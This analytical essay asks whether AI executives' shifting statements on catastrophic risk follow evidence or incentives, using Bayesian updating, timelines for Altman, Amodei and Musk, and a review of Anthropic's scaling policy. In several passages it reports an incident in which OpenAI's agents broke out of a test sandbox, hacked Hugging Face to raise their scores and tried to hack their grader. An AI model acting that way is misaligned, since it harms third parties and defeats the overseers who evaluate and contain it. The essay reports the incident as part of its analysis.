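It is easy to accuse people of motivated reasoning, and critics of the AI companies are open to the same charge. An academic who dismisses the danger from AI has a reputation to protect. One participant told Field and colleagues that people who raise such scenarios in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot," and another said that academics fear losing funding. Safety researchers would have less work if AI proved harmless. Authors and campaigners on every side have audiences who expect a particular answer.

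Correlations between opinions can't show whether someone is deceiving themselves. In the survey of AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people who wanted to develop human-level AI soon agreed more strongly than the whole sample that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4, compared with 2.8). Wanting the technology may have led them to believe this, but someone who had concluded on good evidence that AI is easy to switch off would also reasonably want it sooner.

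Babcock and Loewenstein randomly assigned students to opposite sides of a legal case. After reading the same pages, the two sides gave predictions of the judge's award that differed by thousands of dollars, so bias must have been at work. But the gap didn't show which side's prediction was closer to the actual award. Similarly, an observer who finds that an executive has an interest in believing something should check the belief more carefully, but that interest doesn't refute it.

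An accusation of motivated reasoning is worth making only if it predicts something that would be surprising if the person were reasoning well. A critic might predict that an executive will demand stronger proof from a study showing that his firm speeds up the AI race than from an equally good study showing that it makes rivals safer. The executive's published comments on past studies could prove the critic wrong. The accusation is uninformative if the critic would call him self-deceived whichever study he accepted.

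## Telling new evidence from changed incentives when statements shift

In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of things going really, really badly at 25 percent. A year later he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high," while calling on the whole industry to slow down. He may have learned something in between, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and that may have changed what he said or even what he believed. *Incentive drift* is a change in what someone says or believes that follows their interests rather than new evidence. An observer can't detect it from a single remark, but a series of dated remarks provides more evidence.

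### Honest changes of mind are unpredictable

Suppose an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and expects the result of a safety test next month. He thinks the model has a one in four chance of failing, which would raise his estimate to 55 percent, and a three in four chance of passing, which would lower it to 15 percent.

0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 13.75% + 11.25% = 25%

If someone updates honestly, their estimate of a risk today equals the expected value of their estimate tomorrow. An executive who expected to be less worried next month would already have a reason to be less worried today.

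That doesn't make rises and falls equally likely. This executive's estimate will probably fall by 10 points, but it might rise by 30. Someone whose estimate falls a little in every quiet year and rises sharply after an accident may be reasoning well.

When an executive's risk estimate changes in response to new evidence, nothing he already knew should predict the direction of the change, because he should already have taken it into account. An observer who knows more, such as an engineer who has seen a test result the executive hasn't, can sometimes predict it. But executives already know about a share offering planned months ahead, so if their risk estimates reliably fell as their companies' offerings approached, something other than new evidence would be moving them.

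A single convenient change in someone's statements is weak evidence that incentives caused it. If an honest speaker's changes happen to suit his interests half the time, a speaker who always drifts toward his interests is only twice as likely to make a convenient change. After four convenient changes in a row, the ratio would be 16 to 1. But the observer has to decide beforehand which direction is convenient, because choosing afterward can make every change look suspicious. For example, critics say that frightening talk helps Anthropic sell AI, but nervous investors also give it a reason to sound calm.

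Even people with nothing to gain misjudge new evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An executive might therefore make too much of a minor incident and too little of a serious one, whatever his interests.

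### A test for minds that change too much

Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) turns the rule about honest updating into a statistical test. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the person's credence, so it is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A person who keeps changing his mind by large amounts without becoming any surer is probably overreacting.

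They illustrate this with someone watching two coin tosses, who starts with a 25 percent credence that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

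The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75). Any other kind of evidence would give the same average, provided the person started at 25 percent, updated correctly and eventually learned the answer.

An observer can in principle apply this to one person. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, someone who starts at 25 percent and updates correctly has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above about 2.35. Ten swings between 25 and 75 percent would exceed that. The test is more powerful with many people. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters' predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 percent more movement than there should have been. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others.

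A few loose public remarks aren't enough for the test. A jump from 10 to 25 percent, Amodei's lowest and highest figures, adds only 0.0225 to the total, so he would have to go back and forth between them more than 100 times to fail. "Not all that high" isn't a number. Every estimate must also concern the same event, and the executives' definitions have varied. Long gaps between remarks aren't a problem, because the rule applies to whatever dates the observer sees.

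Even with better data, the test would be poor at catching incentive drift, which is likely to be slow and in one direction. An executive whose risk estimate fell from 25 to 5 percent in one-point steps would produce a total movement of 0.002. Augenblick and Rabin show that an observer can't reject a single sequence like that for moving too little, because an honest person who watched a danger pass day by day might produce it too. For executives, an observer has to rely on the simpler idea behind the test and ask whether the speaker's known interests predicted the change.

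### Three timelines

Sam Altman wrote about the danger of AI before he had an AI company. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and noted that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. In the sequel, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he argued for regulation. In December 2015, he and Elon Musk became co-chairs of the newly announced OpenAI, according to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

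Altman's tone was very different by June 2025, when he published the essay "The Gentle Singularity." In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) reported that Altman believed humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman was still cheerful a year later, in a podcast that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

| Date | What Altman said or did | Evidence by then | Interests |
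|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Mostly theoretical arguments; he thought such AI was probably decades away | Ran a start-up investor, Y Combinator; no AI company until December |
| May 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction risk | GPT-4, released in March | Microsoft's backing; Congress was considering regulation |
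| June 2025 | Wrote that "the takeoff has started" and hoped it would go smoothly | AI tools that sped up programming and research | OpenAI was raising money and changing its legal structure |
| October 2025 | Answered "Yes" when asked if superintelligence was still the greatest threat | Much the same as in June | OpenAI completed the restructuring that month |
| July 2026 | Predicted that superintelligence would be "hugely positive" | The Hugging Face attack, if he recorded the podcast after it | OpenAI had filed confidentially for a share offering |
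| 12 September 2026 | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | The attack and outside investigations of it | OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack; public alarm was high |

Altman first expressed his fear of AI before OpenAI existed, so he can't have invented it to sell the company's products. His optimism is easier to suspect because it became prominent as the company's need for money grew.

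Amodei's risk percentages have changed much less than his opinion about slowing down. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, but that over the previous few months he had become convinced the industry must do it.

| Date | What Amodei said | Evidence by then | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 to 20 percent, or up to 25 percent in another remark | Models that, he now says, could not deceive or hack to any significant degree | A two-year-old company that needed investors; he testified to the Senate in July |
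| September 2025 | 25 percent | More capable models, which could increasingly act on their own | A feud with the White House over safety |
| January 2026 | Warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage | Further progress of the same kind | Anthropic was preparing to list its shares |
| 12 September 2026 | The chance of things going wrong is "not all that high," but "we must slow the pace" | The Hugging Face attack; AI speeding up AI research | A listing only weeks away, at a hoped-for $2 trillion; a former employee's warning four days earlier |
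| 19 November 2026 | Promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make AI safe | Much the same as in September | Anthropic's shares began trading that day |

Semafor reported on 3 December 2025 that Anthropic had already hired a law firm to work on the listing, and that a private funding round at the time valued the company at $300 billion. The November promise comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

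Musk feared AI early. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records his $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks.

| Date | What Musk said or did | Evidence by then | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2015 | Called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million | Mostly theoretical arguments | Tesla and SpaceX; no AI company until December 2015 |
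| March 2023 | Signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months | GPT-4, released that month | Was setting up xAI, a rival lab, which he announced in July |
| By June 2025 | Put the risk as high as 20 percent | More capable models | xAI was competing for money and staff |
| July 2026 | Wrote "We are in the Singularity" | The Hugging Face attack and other recent advances | SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed its shares in June |
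| 12 September 2026 | Wrote "Dario is right" | The attack; AI speeding up AI research | Anthropic was renting computing power from SpaceX |

Musk's stated fear of AI has hardly changed in more than a decade, although his incentives have changed several times. This is some evidence that those incentives didn't create the fear. But his conduct has changed a great deal, from paying for safety research to building frontier AI.

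### Changes that aren't changes of mind

An observer should first check whether someone's belief changed at all, because the same belief can produce different answers to different questions. In 2025, for example, the chief executive of Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom) without defining the term or giving a time frame. In 2026 Anderson Cooper asked him about AI killing all humans. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, that question followed up on warnings about this decade and the next ten years.

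Suppose Amodei's 25 percent included a 10 percent chance that most people would die, and that he expected half of that risk to fall within ten years. He could then have told Cooper "5 percent," or "not all that high," without having changed his mind.

What people say also depends on their audience. Altman wrote "The Gentle Singularity" for his blog, where he could choose which subjects to dwell on. Four months later, when someone asked him directly about the threat to mankind's existence, he gave the same answer as in 2015. His emphasis had changed, but there is little sign that he ranked the dangers differently. Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* mainly criticizes Altman for naming solving alignment as the first step without hinting that it might be hard.

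Journalists also filter what executives say. CBS interviewed Amodei in September 2026 and published the interview as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*. An account of it in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, includes his remarks that this was no reason to panic or shut everything down, and that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Someone who compared the CBS headline with a more cheerful quotation might conclude that he had changed his mind, even though both came from the same interview.

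An executive's statements can also move closer to a belief that hasn't changed. In the same round of interviews, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He has an interest in contrasting himself with his rivals. But if he is right, some executives who began to sound alarmed in 2026 may have been alarmed for years and spoken up when it became easier.

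### Four checks

**Did he cite a specific observation?** Someone who has changed his mind because of evidence should be able to say what the evidence was and why he hadn't expected it, since an event he fully expected should hardly change his mind. Amodei does this well in his September essay, where he names the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI now helps to build AI. He also told CBS that he didn't think he had fully grasped what such fast progress would be like. He forecasts that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, a claim that others can examine.

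Altman's 2025 essay offers weaker evidence. He observed that the approach to superintelligence had been much less weird than it seemed it should be. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the world starts to look weird when something is built, not when people are close to building it. The calm of 2025 was therefore poor evidence that superintelligence would arrive gently. Musk's three-word statement of support in September cited no evidence.

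**Did people without the same interest move too?** Two well-known researchers also spoke about the risk that month. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate," and Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Both spoke before Amodei published his essay, so they weren't following him.

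However, neither is clear evidence of a shift. Hinton has usually said 10 to 20 percent, so his answer was at the bottom of his old range. He agreed with the alarmed researchers about the level of risk without becoming more alarmed himself. Semafor presents Christiano as having long believed that developers would make AI safe, but in 2023 he had already put the chance of most people dying at about 20 percent. He seems instead to have changed his view of how soon the danger will come. He was also taking a job at OpenAI to help make its work safer, so he wasn't entirely disinterested.

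Forecasting panels would be a better comparison if they answered the same question before and after the attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which months of argument changed few minds, could serve as a baseline. If the same people raised their estimates sharply after July 2026, the new evidence would be a more likely reason than persuasion. If their estimates stayed the same, an executive who changed his would have to explain what additional information he had.

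Whether the change ran against Amodei's interest depends on who slows down. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Almost $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, about twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. To pay these bills, Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing, and new models drive sales. Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors.

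Slowing down alone would therefore clearly be against Anthropic's interest. But Amodei asked for limits on everyone, which would protect his company from the danger of slowing down alone. He took only one step without waiting for others, which was to admit outside evaluators, and that was a much smaller sacrifice.

Musk could either lose or gain from an AI slowdown. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. He gains if Anthropic does well, and a slowdown that reduced its need for computing power could cost him money later. But a slowdown would also give xAI time to catch up with any lab ahead of it. An observer can't tell which interest is stronger, so they can infer almost nothing about Musk's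 beliefs from his statement that "Dario is right."

Amodei's conduct also changed, to a limited extent. Anthropic delayed training a model, as he announced in November. In his essay, Amodei writes that companies must pursue AI self-improvement very carefully, "if at all." But a month later, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that self-improvement was its core business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. The two positions are compatible if self-improvement can be made safe, but we might expect someone who had just become much more afraid of it to choose a different plan.

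Observers have one baseline for measuring later changes. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research on safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If Amodei's new concern has affected his company's priorities, the same measurement should give a higher figure for a week in 2027. OpenAI shelved a model within weeks of Altman's post, but it had ordinary commercial reasons to do so. Musk's post did not commit xAI to any action.

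### Autumn 2026

The events of that summer and autumn are hard to interpret because new evidence and new incentives arrived together.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares, and three days later proposes slowing down if its rivals verifiably do too |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
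| 26 August | METR publishes an investigation of the attack |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman and Musk agree |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the training delay |

**The evidence reading.** OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment. According to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software, used it to reach the open internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. They broke in and took information that raised their scores. Amodei draws on METR's investigation when he describes the swarm as a collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack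 the system grading them. He published his essay 17 days after the investigation appeared, which is about as long as he might have needed to read it, consult his colleagues and write a plan.

AI researchers had predicted for years that capable systems might pursue goals in harmful and unexpected ways. Seeing it happen at this scale, outside a laboratory, is a good reason to become more worried. But Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group didn't draw that conclusion. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Reasonable people could differ in how much the attack changes their views.

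Amodei's milder words about the risk are consistent with this reading. The attack could have convinced him that an extra year of research would be worth much more than in 2023, even if his estimate of the overall danger hadn't changed. He might also have expected the industry to respond to his call, which would lower the total risk.

Changed incentives could explain the essay's timing. It appeared 53 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack but only four days after Coxon resigned. By then, millions of people had heard that Anthropic's staff feared for everyone's lives, and its chief executive would have found it hard to stay silent weeks before a listing. The attack had also embarrassed his main rival, although he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

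Amodei's new description of the risk, that the danger depends on the path taken, was also convenient. Legislators can take it as a reason to act, and investors can take it as reassurance that a responsible company will be fine. He may have chosen it because it is more accurate, as he says, but it would also suit someone thinking mainly about the listing.

Altman had stronger reasons than Amodei to endorse pacing, because his company's agents had carried out the attack and refusing to support restraint would have looked terrible. He had been "hugely positive" on a late-July podcast and endorsed pacing only after the alarm spread. That looks like drift, but the podcast may have been recorded before the attack, and a person can believe that superintelligence will be wonderful if companies build it slowly enough.

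Looking for times when only the evidence or only the incentives changed can help an observer tell which one prompted a statement. Anthropic began preparing its listing at least nine months before Amodei's essay, so the prospect of selling shares can't by itself explain why he spoke in September. The attack can't explain everything either, since Anthropic had already made its conditional offer to slow down in June. Faster AI-assisted research could explain that offer, but so could the confidential filing three days before it.

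The timing therefore counts somewhat against the listing as the main cause of the September essay, but it doesn't show whether Amodei was responding to the attack or to the public alarm. The most useful evidence would be drafts, emails or minutes written between 21 July and 8 September, after OpenAI disclosed the attack and before Coxon resigned. If Amodei was already arguing for a slowdown in August, the alarm didn't cause his opinion, though it may have affected when he published it. The same kind of record could confirm or refute Altman's claim that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

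Amodei's next statements will also help separate new evidence from changed incentives. He repeated his promise to pace AI on the day the shares began trading, when Anthropic had already raised its money, and announced the delay 11 days later. Someone who had adopted caution only to sell the offering could have dropped it once the money was raised. But The Tech Portal reports that the founders can't freely sell their remaining shares for up to a year, so he still had a financial interest in the share price.

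If he sounds less worried after those restrictions end in late 2027, critics should look at what has happened in the meantime before calling it drift. After a year without another serious incident, an honest person's estimate of the risk should usually be a little lower. A sharp change in tone after a year of worsening incidents would be much harder to defend.

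## Predicting what a sincere believer would do and scoring the record

Once people know what an executive did, they can make almost any explanation fit. His admirers can explain a delayed model as caution and a released one as a responsible firm keeping its influence, while his critics can call the delay a stunt and the release greed. An analyst can guard against this by writing down what each explanation predicts before looking at the record. Analysts who follow the subject can't do this perfectly for autumn 2026, because they already know about Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's shelved model. But they can ask a colleague who hasn't followed the news to write the predictions, or make predictions about 2027 instead.

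### What a sincere executive would do

Suppose an executive sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. His actions depend on how he weighs a catastrophe against the benefits of AI, and on how he thinks his own firm affects the risk.

| His view of his firm | He puts avoiding catastrophe first | He accepts the risk for the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers the risk | Stays, slows down if that doesn't cost him too much influence, and lobbies for rules that bind everyone | Stays and races, taking precautions that cost little time |
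| It makes no difference | Stays or quits for personal reasons, and lobbies for rules that bind everyone | Stays and races, and resists rules that would delay the benefits |
| It raises the risk | Quits or closes the firm, and says why | Races if taking part is worth more to him than the added risk |

An executive in the top left cell still has to choose a speed. Say he puts the risk at 27 percent if he quits and 25 percent if he races. If he thinks slowing down would lower it to 24 percent, he should slow down. If he thinks slowing down would let a careless rival take the lead and raise it to 26 percent, he should race. A two-point disagreement about rivals can reverse his conduct, so a firm's speed is weak evidence of whether its head is sincere.

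Lobbying is easier to predict. If a rule that bound every developer would cut the risk to 15 percent, everyone in the left-hand column should want it, unless they expect governments to write or enforce it badly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreed limit on how fast AI capability grows each year, and an international authority to inspect the largest projects. But the head of a leading firm might ask for the same things in public without being sincere. An executive's private requests are better evidence, and so is support for rules that would hurt his own firm most.

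A sincere executive should also be able to say what would make him stop, and his answer should reflect his reason for building. If he stays because his firm lowers the risk, he should stop when it no longer does, so his stopping condition should mention his rivals. If he accepts the risk for the benefits, his condition should be a probability of catastrophe above which the risk outweighs them, which is 33 percent for someone who considers catastrophe twice as bad as success is good.

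### Which acts tell the explanations apart

The table below compares ten acts with the five explanations. The entries are judgments about what each kind of executive would do, and another analyst might change some of them.

| Act | Thinks taking part lowers the risk | Accepts the risk for the benefits | Constrained by the firm | Compartmentalized or self-deceived | Insincere | Does it discriminate? |
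|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps building | likely | likely | likely | likely | likely | No |
| Publishes a warning | likely | possible | possible | possible | likely | Hardly |
| Calls in public for rules that bind everyone | likely | possible | likely | possible | likely | Hardly |
| Asks for equally strict rules in private | likely | unlikely | likely | possible | unlikely | **Yes** |
| Takes an expensive precaution with no business benefit | likely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | **Yes** |
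| Objects inside the firm before the outcome is known | possible | unlikely | likely | unlikely | unlikely | **Yes** |
| Speeds up when a rival pauses | unlikely | likely | possible | possible | likely | **Yes** |
| Quits and says why | unlikely | unlikely | possible | unlikely | unlikely | **Yes**, but rare |
| Names an observation that would make him stop, and a judge | likely | possible | possible | unlikely | unlikely | **Yes** |
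| Stops when that observation arrives | likely | likely | possible | unlikely | unlikely | **Yes**, strongly |

People argue most about the top row, whether an executive keeps building, but it is the least useful for judging sincerity. If 95 percent of sincere executives and 98 percent of insincere ones would keep building, the likelihood ratio is 0.97. An analyst who was 40 percent confident that an executive was sincere should lower that to 39 percent on learning that the executive is still building.

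Other kinds of evidence need only a line each:

- **Security:** Any firm wants to keep thieves out, so OpenAI's pause of a quarter of its production engineering projects for a security sprint, which Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports, hardly discriminates.
- **Safety budgets:** A rising share of computing power is better evidence than a large sum, because a growing company spends more on everything.
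- **Governance:** Admitting evaluators who can publish without the company's editorial control, as Infobae says Anthropic promised to do, counts for more than appointing advisers and less than letting outsiders block a model.
- **Liability:** Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that obeying AI laws shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits, but an executive who thought his models harmless could say so too.
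- **Personal preparations:** A bunker fits a fear of war or pandemics equally well, and a billionaire would hardly notice the price.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst is 40 percent confident that an executive is sincere, meaning that he believes the risk he states. The executive then takes an expensive precaution that brings no business benefit. The analyst thinks 40 percent of sincere executives would have done this and 20 percent of insincere ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The numbers are illustrative.

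Out of 100 such executives, 40 would be sincere, and 16 of those would take the precaution. Of the 60 insincere ones, 12 would also take it. Since 16 of the 28 who take the precaution are sincere, the analyst should now be 57 percent confident that this executive is sincere.

"Sincere" covers four of the five explanations, and the precaution doesn't support them all.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of taking the precaution | Both | After |
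|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks taking part lowers the risk | 16% | 70% | 11.2% | 40.0% |
| Accepts the risk for the benefits | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Constrained by the firm | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Compartmentalized or self-deceived | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Insincere | 60% | 20% | 12.0% | 42.9% |

The analyst gets the last column by dividing each figure in the "Both" column by that column's total, 28 percent. Sincerity has become more likely overall, but three of the four sincere explanations have become less likely. Reporting only the 57 percent therefore leaves out most of what the analyst learned from the precaution.

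The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. If the executive had not taken the precaution, the ratio would have been 60/80, or 0.75.

| Confidence in sincerity beforehand | After the precaution (ratio 2) | After no precaution (ratio 0.75) | After much stronger evidence (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8% | 53% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 77% |
| 40% | 57% | 33% | 87% |
| 60% | 75% | 53% | 94% |
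| 80% | 89% | 75% | 98% |

Nobody has measured how many AI executives are sincere, so we can't say which row is right. A skeptic who puts the probability of an executive's sincerity at 10 percent and an admirer who puts it at 80 can agree on how strongly a precaution counts as evidence and still reach different conclusions. Analysts should therefore publish their likelihood ratios as well as their conclusions, so that readers can apply the ratios to their own starting probabilities.

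### Counting one decision several times

An analyst who has several pieces of evidence can multiply their likelihood ratios only if each piece adds something new. If a delay has a ratio of 2 and an essay about the dangers of AI has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 3, which would raise the analyst's probability from 40 to 67 percent.

That is a mistake if the essay announces the delay, because nearly any company that made such a sacrifice would publicize it, whatever its leaders believed. The analyst has to estimate how likely the essay was given that the company had already decided on the delay. If 90 percent of sincere executives and 90 percent of insincere ones would have written the essay after deciding on the delay, its ratio is 1, and the analyst should stay at 57 percent.

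Someone who counted Anthropic's prospectus, Amodei's essay and the news reports about the delay as three separate acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would reach 84 percent from evidence of only one decision.

Some of the essay's contents deserve separate treatment. One is the pause on general releases, reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause was another decision with its own costs, but it probably came from the same discussions as the training delay, so an analyst might give it a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2, which would bring the total to 63 percent.

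Critics also count the same event twice. Tech Trenches lists the prospectus and the essay as separate warnings, each issued around the time of a launch or a financing event. But the prospectus was part of a financing event, because Anthropic published it to sell shares.

### Stopping conditions

An executive who says what would make him stop is predicting his own conduct, so the analyst does not have to guess what a sincere person would do. Naming a precise condition is also uncomfortable for an insincere executive, because everyone may later be able to see that it has been met.

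Suppose 30 percent of sincere executives would name a precise condition that might well arise within a few years, but only 5 percent of insincere ones would. Naming one would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise an analyst's probability that an executive is sincere from 40 to 80 percent. A vague condition, or one very unlikely to arise, would have a ratio close to 1.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The condition for stopping is a change of belief rather than an event, and he doesn't say who "we" are. Hardly any evidence could refute the belief that AI can be built safely, since every known safety method could fail and he might still think a better one was possible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if AI can't be built safely, or to stop if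 he does. The worry is reasonable, because the people who would have to notice have more to lose by noticing than almost anyone else. In 2024 Amodei told TIME, for *Inside Anthropic*, that what the dangers really are is "an empirical question." If so, he should be able to name a result that would make him stop.

Anthropic once had a more definite condition for pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

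Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The danger levels had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high.
- Governments had been slow to act.
- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

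Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations. The table compares these promises with the old pledge and with statements from OpenAI.

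| Statement | What would trigger it | What would follow | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its models reach the next level of danger before the safeguards are ready | A pause | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026, if it leads | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
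| Anthropic's policy, July 2026, if rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | A delay until Anthropic matches them | The same two people |
| Amodei, November 2026 | "We" come to believe that AI can't be built safely | Anthropic stops | Not stated |
| Altman, September 2026 | Developers can't make a strong case that a system will stay under human control | They don't train it | Not stated |
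| OpenAI, November 2026 | Superintelligence would mean surrendering human control | OpenAI never builds it | Not stated |

The promise about leading is a good test of Anthropic's stated reason for the change, which was that careless rivals would set the pace if it paused alone. That reason doesn't apply when no rival is close, and Anthropic kept the pause for that case. A company that only wanted an excuse might have dropped the pause altogether. But Amodei says American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close behind.

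Amodei's November statement seems to go further than the policy, because it has no exception for when rivals keep building AI. The two are compatible, since having a careful firm in the lead does no good if there is no safe way to build AI. But they leave a wide range of cases unclear. For example, if Amodei came to think that the risk was 50 percent with Anthropic and 51 percent without it, it is not clear from either statement that he would stop.

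Under most of these promises, the company itself makes the final judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers can publish criticism, but the policy doesn't let them block a model.

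Anthropic can also change the test. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost, or if AI's contribution to research has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that AI's help doesn't count if overall progress isn't speeding up. In November the evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from the company's own use of AI. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capability and a stricter baseline, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has met the definition. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that an analyst should ask the company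 whether it has decided the definition is met, and why.

According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an article in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and later moved them. If moving a threshold is that common, it shows little about what any one executive believes. A sincere leader who thinks his firm makes AI safer would drop a pledge that might let careless rivals get ahead, and an insincere leader would drop the same pledge when it became expensive.

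The change does make later promises less informative. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that new ones will be harder to trust. Karnofsky (2024) had already defended such revisions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comparing companies' early commitments to the first version of a product, which they should release quickly and improve. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company and argued for the 2026 change, so he is not a neutral judge. The record on his two criteria is that Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and said in July that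 the threshold for automated research had proved difficult to define.

A board member defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens would tempt him. An executive who takes the danger of motivated reasoning seriously should likewise want some binding commitments.

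In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually concrete promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though OpenAI would have judged whether that condition was met. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential." An analyst can check that promise against OpenAI's conduct without knowing what anyone there believed.

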